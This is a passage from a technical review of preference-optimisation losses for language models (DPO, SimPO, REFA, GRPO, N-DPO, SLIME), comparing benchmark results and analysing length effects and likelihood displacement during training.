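Tülu 3's developers also tested whether making more pairs from the same UltraFeedback responses would help. When they raised the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000, nearly all six possible pairs per prompt, average performance stayed about the same, and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. Adding new prompts brought noticeable gains. These results suggest that developers shouldn't expect much from longer lists when they could collect more prompts instead, though the Tülu 3 team didn't test a list-wise loss.

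Other projects have followed the same recipe:

- *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses length-normalised DPO with β = 5 to train OLMo 2, another Allen Institute model, on its official preference data. The researchers store the reference model's log-probabilities before training.
- In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the researchers adopt Tülu 3's loss with the same β and tune only the learning rate and batch size.
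- *WildTrace* (2026) also has a β of 5 in its DPO training of an Olmo 3 model. That value suggests the length-normalised form, since it would be extremely large for ordinary DPO.

*Olmo 3* (2025) explains why its developers kept a preference stage. Further supervised training on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made their model worse. The same responses became useful when the developers paired them with much poorer ones and trained the model to prefer the better response in each pair. Their explanation, which they call delta learning, is that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one.

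The most recent example is Violetto, a mathematics model with one billion parameters. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used length-normalised DPO with a frozen reference model and, again, a β of 5. They trained on mathematics pairs from the Olmo 3 project, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The stage lasted only 140 updates, or about 18,000 pairs. Violetto's 94 per cent on the 2026 AIME competition can't be credited to this stage, because the developers also trained the model on 5.5 million worked solutions from another model and then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning.

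These choices show that a reference model is practical to use and that length-normalised DPO works across models of very different sizes. They are weaker evidence that length-normalised DPO is better than SimPO. Most of the projects took their β, and probably their loss, from Tülu 3, so their agreement is closer to one decision than to five. Developers also have good reason to reuse a recipe that works instead of running a full comparison, and they judge it on a wide range of abilities, so SimPO's advantage in chat matters less to them.

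### Group-based reinforcement learning

Violetto's later training used a type of method that takes many responses per prompt and can work without a reference model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight answers are right and a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get +0.25 each and the wrong ones −0.75. The advantages sum to zero, as do the gradients on the scores in a pair-wise or list-wise loss. Prignano and colleagues used this group average in the first two of their three reinforcement-learning runs. They discarded groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong, since every advantage would be zero. Their policy loss has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. It limits how far the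 policy can move from the recent version that wrote the responses, by ignoring updates that would increase an already large change in a token's probability. Violetto's success doesn't show that offline methods can safely drop the reference model, because Violetto was trained on fresh responses. Its rewards were also for correct final answers, whereas the online runs in which Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus used a learned reward model, which a policy can exploit more easily.

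## What happens to likelihood and length during training

Measurements of token probabilities and answer lengths help explain why a loss does well or badly on benchmarks. They suggest that dividing log-probability by length matters most when there is no reference model, and that a chosen response can become less likely during training whether or not there is a reference model.

### Dividing by length

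Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO and retrained Mistral 7B base. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent. Combining this with their results for two forms of DPO separates the effects of length and the reference model:

| | Summed log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference model | 15.1 | 21.0 |
| Without a reference model | 11.9 | 21.5 |

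Dividing by length added 5.9 points with a reference model and 9.6 without one. The reference-free losses also had a target margin, but the margin probably matters little for the comparison of summed losses, because adding one to DPO changed its score by only 0.1.

The drop makes sense given how a summed loss treats pairs of unequal length. In the earlier example, a 200-token chosen response starts 22 points behind a 100-token rejected one, and its typical token probability has to rise from 0.80 to 0.89 to close the gap. If the shorter response is the chosen one, it starts 22 points ahead, so the loss is already close to zero and the pair has almost no effect on training. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

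This fits the correlation between response length and average log-likelihood, which was much stronger for the summed reference-free loss (0.82) than for SimPO (0.34). With SimPO, longer responses still tend to have a higher average log-likelihood.

### Cutting a response short

Later tokens in a response are often easier to predict, because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, plotted this for UltraFeedback responses under the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B base models, and found that average uncertainty per token fell as length increased. They argue that this creates a shortcut for any loss that divides by length. With u(y) = −a(y) for the average uncertainty, the argument has three steps:

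1. Making a rejected response less likely reduces the loss, so ∂L/∂u < 0.
2. For at least some coherent responses, uncertainty falls with length, so ∂u/∂|y| < 0. This step is a conjecture.
3. By the chain rule, the effect of length on the loss is the product of these two negative quantities, which is positive:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial |y|}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial |y|}>0$$

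Shortening a rejected response can lower the loss. For example, if the first 50 tokens of a rejected response each have probability 0.5 and the next 150 each have probability 0.8, the geometric mean is 0.71. Cutting the response to 100 tokens lowers the mean to 0.63, although no token has become less likely. With SimPO's β at 2.5, this increases the margin between the chosen and rejected responses by 0.29.

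The weakness of this argument is that training on a fixed dataset can't shorten a rejected response. It can only change token probabilities, including that of the end-of-sequence token, which stops generation. Rejected responses normally include this token, so making them less likely also makes the model less likely to stop where they stop. Lowering the probability of earlier tokens makes the alternatives more likely, including an early stop, but the probability of stopping mid-sentence is usually tiny to begin with.

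The argument applies more naturally to training in rounds, where the policy generates the next set of responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues don't measure whether rejected responses get shorter. Their plots show that SimPO's answers are shorter than REFA's, but that could have other causes.

### REFA's loss and its control of stopping

REFA has no reference model. It divides the responses to a prompt into a good set Y⁺, with rewards above the prompt's average, and a bad set Y⁻ containing the rest. With S⁺ and S⁻ for the sums of exp(βa(y)) over the good and bad sets, and c for a constant, the loss is

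$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+c\,\frac{S^-}{S^+}\Big)$$

The four answers about stale bread have marks of 9, 8, 5 and 2, which average 6, so A and B form the good set. The loss raises them together without ranking one above the other, although the likelier one gets the larger push. With one response in each set, the loss is exactly SimPO's with a target margin of log c. The base models use c = 2, which gives a margin of 0.69.

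To discourage early stopping, REFA adds a penalty on the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the end of each response:

$$\lambda\sum_{y}P_\theta(\text{end at }|y|)\,\max(0,\,L_{\max}-|y|)$$

L_max is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. The penalty applies to good and bad responses alike, so it encourages longer answers in general.

The values of λ are tiny, such as 0.00005 for Mistral 7B base, but averaging also makes the main loss's effect on each token small. In a 200-token response that is 200 tokens shorter than the longest, the penalty pushes against the end-of-sequence token with a strength of up to 0.01, while the main loss, with β = 3, pushes on each token with a strength of at most 0.015. In a good response, the penalty can therefore cancel much of the main loss's push towards stopping.

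The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates. W-REFA also adjusts each response's score according to how far its reward is from the average.

| Method | Mistral base: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral base: Arena-Hard | Llama 3 base: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 base: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| REFA-InfoNCA | 20.4 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| REFA, best against the rest | 20.4 | 14.6 | 25.5 | 26.5 |
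| REFA, good set against bad set | 22.8 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 25.4 |
| W-REFA | 24.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 | 23.7 |

W-REFA beat SimPO by 3.1 and 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but hardly at all on Arena-Hard. REFA also trains on more responses per prompt and uses a different loss, so these gains don't show that the shortcut was limiting SimPO. REFA-InfoNCA, which matches the policy's probabilities to shares based on the rewards, had the same stopping penalty and still scored below SimPO on Mistral. The SimPO scores come from the original paper, not from new runs. In a separate test on Mistral, win rates improved with a moderate λ, which is more direct evidence for the penalty. But average length also rose, so the test doesn't show that the penalty worked by blocking a shortcut.

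REFA also led SimPO by 49.7 to 44.7 per cent on Llama 3 Instruct, using responses the model generated itself. That comparison is less fair, because a stronger reward model labelled REFA's data. With a different strong reward model, SimPO reached 53.7 per cent in Meng and colleagues' own later runs.

Answers may also have grown longer when Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues trained the same model in three rounds. REFA's raw win rate exceeded its length-controlled rate by 1.3 points after the first round and by 8.1 points after the third (60.3 against 52.2 per cent). A widening gap like this usually means longer answers.

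Developers can also use the end-of-sequence token to make answers shorter. One variant rewards a high probability of stopping where the training response stops, and its length-controlled win rate peaked when λ was about 0.1. Another sets a budget of 128, 256, 384 or 512 tokens and penalises stopping before it. Average length moved towards the budget as λ increased, but enforcing the budget too strictly lowered answer quality.

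### When both responses become less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability during training that is meant to favour that response. Pair-wise losses allow this because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so both responses can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with three possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each. The only training pair says that B is better than A, and C never appears in the data. The table adds two possible outcomes of training:

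| | A | B | C | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Their total stays the same | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

If the responses have equal lengths, DPO and SimPO each have the same loss in both outcomes, because each loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of B's probability to A's. In the first outcome, C becomes the most likely response although nobody has judged it. C might be another good answer or something the model should never write.

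Im and colleagues attribute the problem to the partition function, which cancels out of the loss. A language model's probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that A and B lose goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

### A few tokens account for most of the fall

Im and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and measured how much each token's log-probability changed relative to the reference model. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall for any token in a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely.

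Their figures for Mistral 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B allow a rough calculation of how much these outlier tokens contribute. They seem to count a token as an outlier if its log-probability fell by more than 2 and it was among the 5 per cent with the largest falls. The last column gives the outliers' share of the net fall over all tokens.

| Model and method | Outliers, % of tokens | Mean change, all tokens | Mean change, outliers | Share of net fall |
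|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 4.9 | −0.30 | −4.1 | 68% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 5.0 | −0.93 | −9.5 | 51% |
| OLMo, DPO | 1.8 | −0.16 | −5.9 | 68% |
| OLMo, SimPO | 0.8 | −0.06 | −4.1 | 54% |

Part of this concentration is unavoidable, because the lowest values in any distribution account for a disproportionate share of a fall. If the changes under DPO on Mistral followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the lowest 5 per cent would account for about 42 per cent of the net fall. The actual share is 68 per cent, which shows an excess of extreme changes.

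The gradient helps explain the excess. If a training step could change the scores of possible next tokens freely, it would change the log-probability of a very unlikely token roughly a hundred times as much as that of a token with probability 0.9. Already improbable tokens can therefore become far less probable while the probabilities of the other tokens in the response hardly change.

Im and colleagues argue that this is why answers can improve while the likelihood of good responses falls. A change confined to a few unlikely tokens has little effect on what the model usually writes. Common outliers on Mistral include line breaks, commas and "the", which supports their argument. But content words were the largest category of outliers for DPO on OLMo, at 36 per cent, so the falls weren't limited to punctuation and filler.

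### Holding the pair's total steady

To reduce displacement, Im and colleagues add a penalty when the two responses' total average likelihood moves away from its starting value:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)+p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\rm ref}(y_w)+p_{\rm ref}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

If A and B are single tokens, the penalty is zero when their total stays at 0.7 and about 0.20λ when it falls to 0.45. The three-response example applies less exactly to long responses, because average likelihoods aren't shares of the model's total probability, and keeping their sum constant doesn't keep the probability of all other responses constant. In practice, the penalty keeps typical token probabilities from rising or falling together.

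N-DPO adds this penalty to length-normalised DPO, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO. The penalty's denominator uses reference probabilities, so N-SimPO is no longer reference-free. But the denominator is fixed for each pair, so developers can store it before training, as they can with DPO's reference probabilities.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. DPOP is DPO with an extra term that penalises drops in the chosen response's likelihood.

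| Method | Mistral: win rate | Llama 3.1: win rate | OLMo: win rate | Mistral: tests | Llama 3.1: tests | OLMo: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3 | 26.7 | 5.2 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 | 25.5 | 8.7 | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |
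| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

N-DPO beat DPO on every measure here. On the two stronger models, its largest relative gain in chat was 15 per cent, on Llama, although the paper's abstract gives it as over 20 per cent. N-SimPO scored slightly below SimPO in chat on Mistral and Llama. On OLMo it did much better in chat but scored 4.8 points lower on the other tests. SimPO did best on OLMo with the smallest learning rate tested, and N-SimPO used one three times as high, which may explain both differences.

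Much of N-DPO's advantage could come from dividing by length. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO raised the win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. But the N-DPO scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results by 1.9 to 4.4 points, and the paper doesn't explain why, so these small gains are weak evidence that the penalty helps.

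The evidence that the penalty prevents displacement is also strongest on Llama, where the chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood with N-DPO but lost likelihood with DPO. The mean change per token was larger with N-DPO than with DPO on both Mistral (−0.48 against −0.30) and OLMo (−0.38 against −0.16). N-DPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's on all three models, which could account for the larger changes. The paper doesn't specify whether these per-token figures come from chosen or rejected responses.

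### SLIME

Another remedy doesn't need a reference model. The loss that Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, propose has three parts, all of which use only the policy's probabilities:

- An SFT term raises the likelihood of the chosen response, with a weight of 0.1.
- A second term penalises very low token probabilities in the rejected response. The penalty becomes substantial below a probability of about 0.29 and grows quickly after that.
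- A preference term raises the chosen response's average log-likelihood relative to the rejected one's. It weakens as the gap passes 1 and stops at 1.5, where the chosen response's average likelihood is about 4.5 times the rejected one's.

The second term can also make some rejected tokens more likely. When the two responses start with equal average likelihoods, the formulas imply a net increase for any rejected token with a probability below about 1.6 per cent. This may protect grammar and formatting in a bad answer, but it could also preserve mistakes.

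Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small base models on UltraFeedback and used separate examples from it for preference training. They trained adapters instead of all the weights.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: MT-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B: Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B: MT-Bench | Qwen3 4B: Arena-Hard | Gemma 3 4B: MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.56 | 7.5 | 5.40 | 32.1 | 4.71 | 7.6 |
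| DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.30 | 39.0 | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 | 5.72 | 25.8 | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 | 5.93 | 39.8 | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest in five of the six columns, but its Arena-Hard leads over DPO on Qwen and Gemma are within the reported margins of error. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because each used the same settings for all three models, and SimPO's reported margin of 0.2 is well below the recommended range of 0.5 to 1.5. SLIME's default exponent, which controls how sharply the second term grows, was the best of five values tested with Gemma on the same two benchmarks.

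The paper attributes SimPO's low scores to "unlearning", in which good responses lose probability, but it includes no measurements of likelihood during training. SimPO's Gemma model scored above the SFT model on MT-Bench but almost zero on Arena-Hard. General unlearning should have lowered both scores, so a problem with how the model generated its Arena-Hard answers is at least as plausible an explanation.

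Removing SLIME's SFT term hurt Gemma more than any other single change, lowering MT-Bench from 6.15 to 5.21. This conflicts with earlier results in which SFT terms hurt ORPO and SimPO in chat. The conflict may arise because SLIME gives the term a small weight, or because its starting models had seen only a third of UltraFeedback during fine-tuning. Removing the penalty on unlikely rejected tokens lowered MT-Bench to 5.74 and Arena-Hard from 13.1 to 12.1, a difference within the margin of error.

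### Does DPO's reference model prevent displacement?

DPO's reference model does not directly stop both responses from becoming less likely. With Δ for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model appears only in Δ, so it affects the strength of the update for a given pair but not its direction, which is set by the bracket and depends only on the policy. If an update lowers the chosen response's likelihood because that response shares words with the rejected one, the reference model does not counteract the drop. The fall in chosen likelihood under DPO on Llama 3.1 shows that this happens in practice.

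The reference model could still limit displacement indirectly by changing when updates shrink. On Mistral, DPO and SimPO used the same learning rate, yet the average fall per token was three times as large with SimPO. SimPO's target margin of 1.6 may explain this, since it keeps updates large for longer. On OLMo, the fall was larger with DPO, but its learning rate was three times SimPO's. These runs can't separate the effect of the reference model from the effects of the margin, β and the division by length.

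N-DPO and N-SimPO use the reference model to set a target for the overall level of the chosen and rejected responses' likelihoods, which pushes them back up when both fall. SLIME's SFT term also counteracts a fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but it keeps raising that likelihood even when neither likelihood has fallen.

A fall in likelihood isn't always harmful. DPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by 2.9 points while the chosen responses became less likely, though Llama's average on the other seven tests fell by 3.3 points. The effect on users depends on which responses become more likely instead, and neither the likelihood curves nor the benchmark averages measure that. Comparing samples from the model before and after training would test this more directly.
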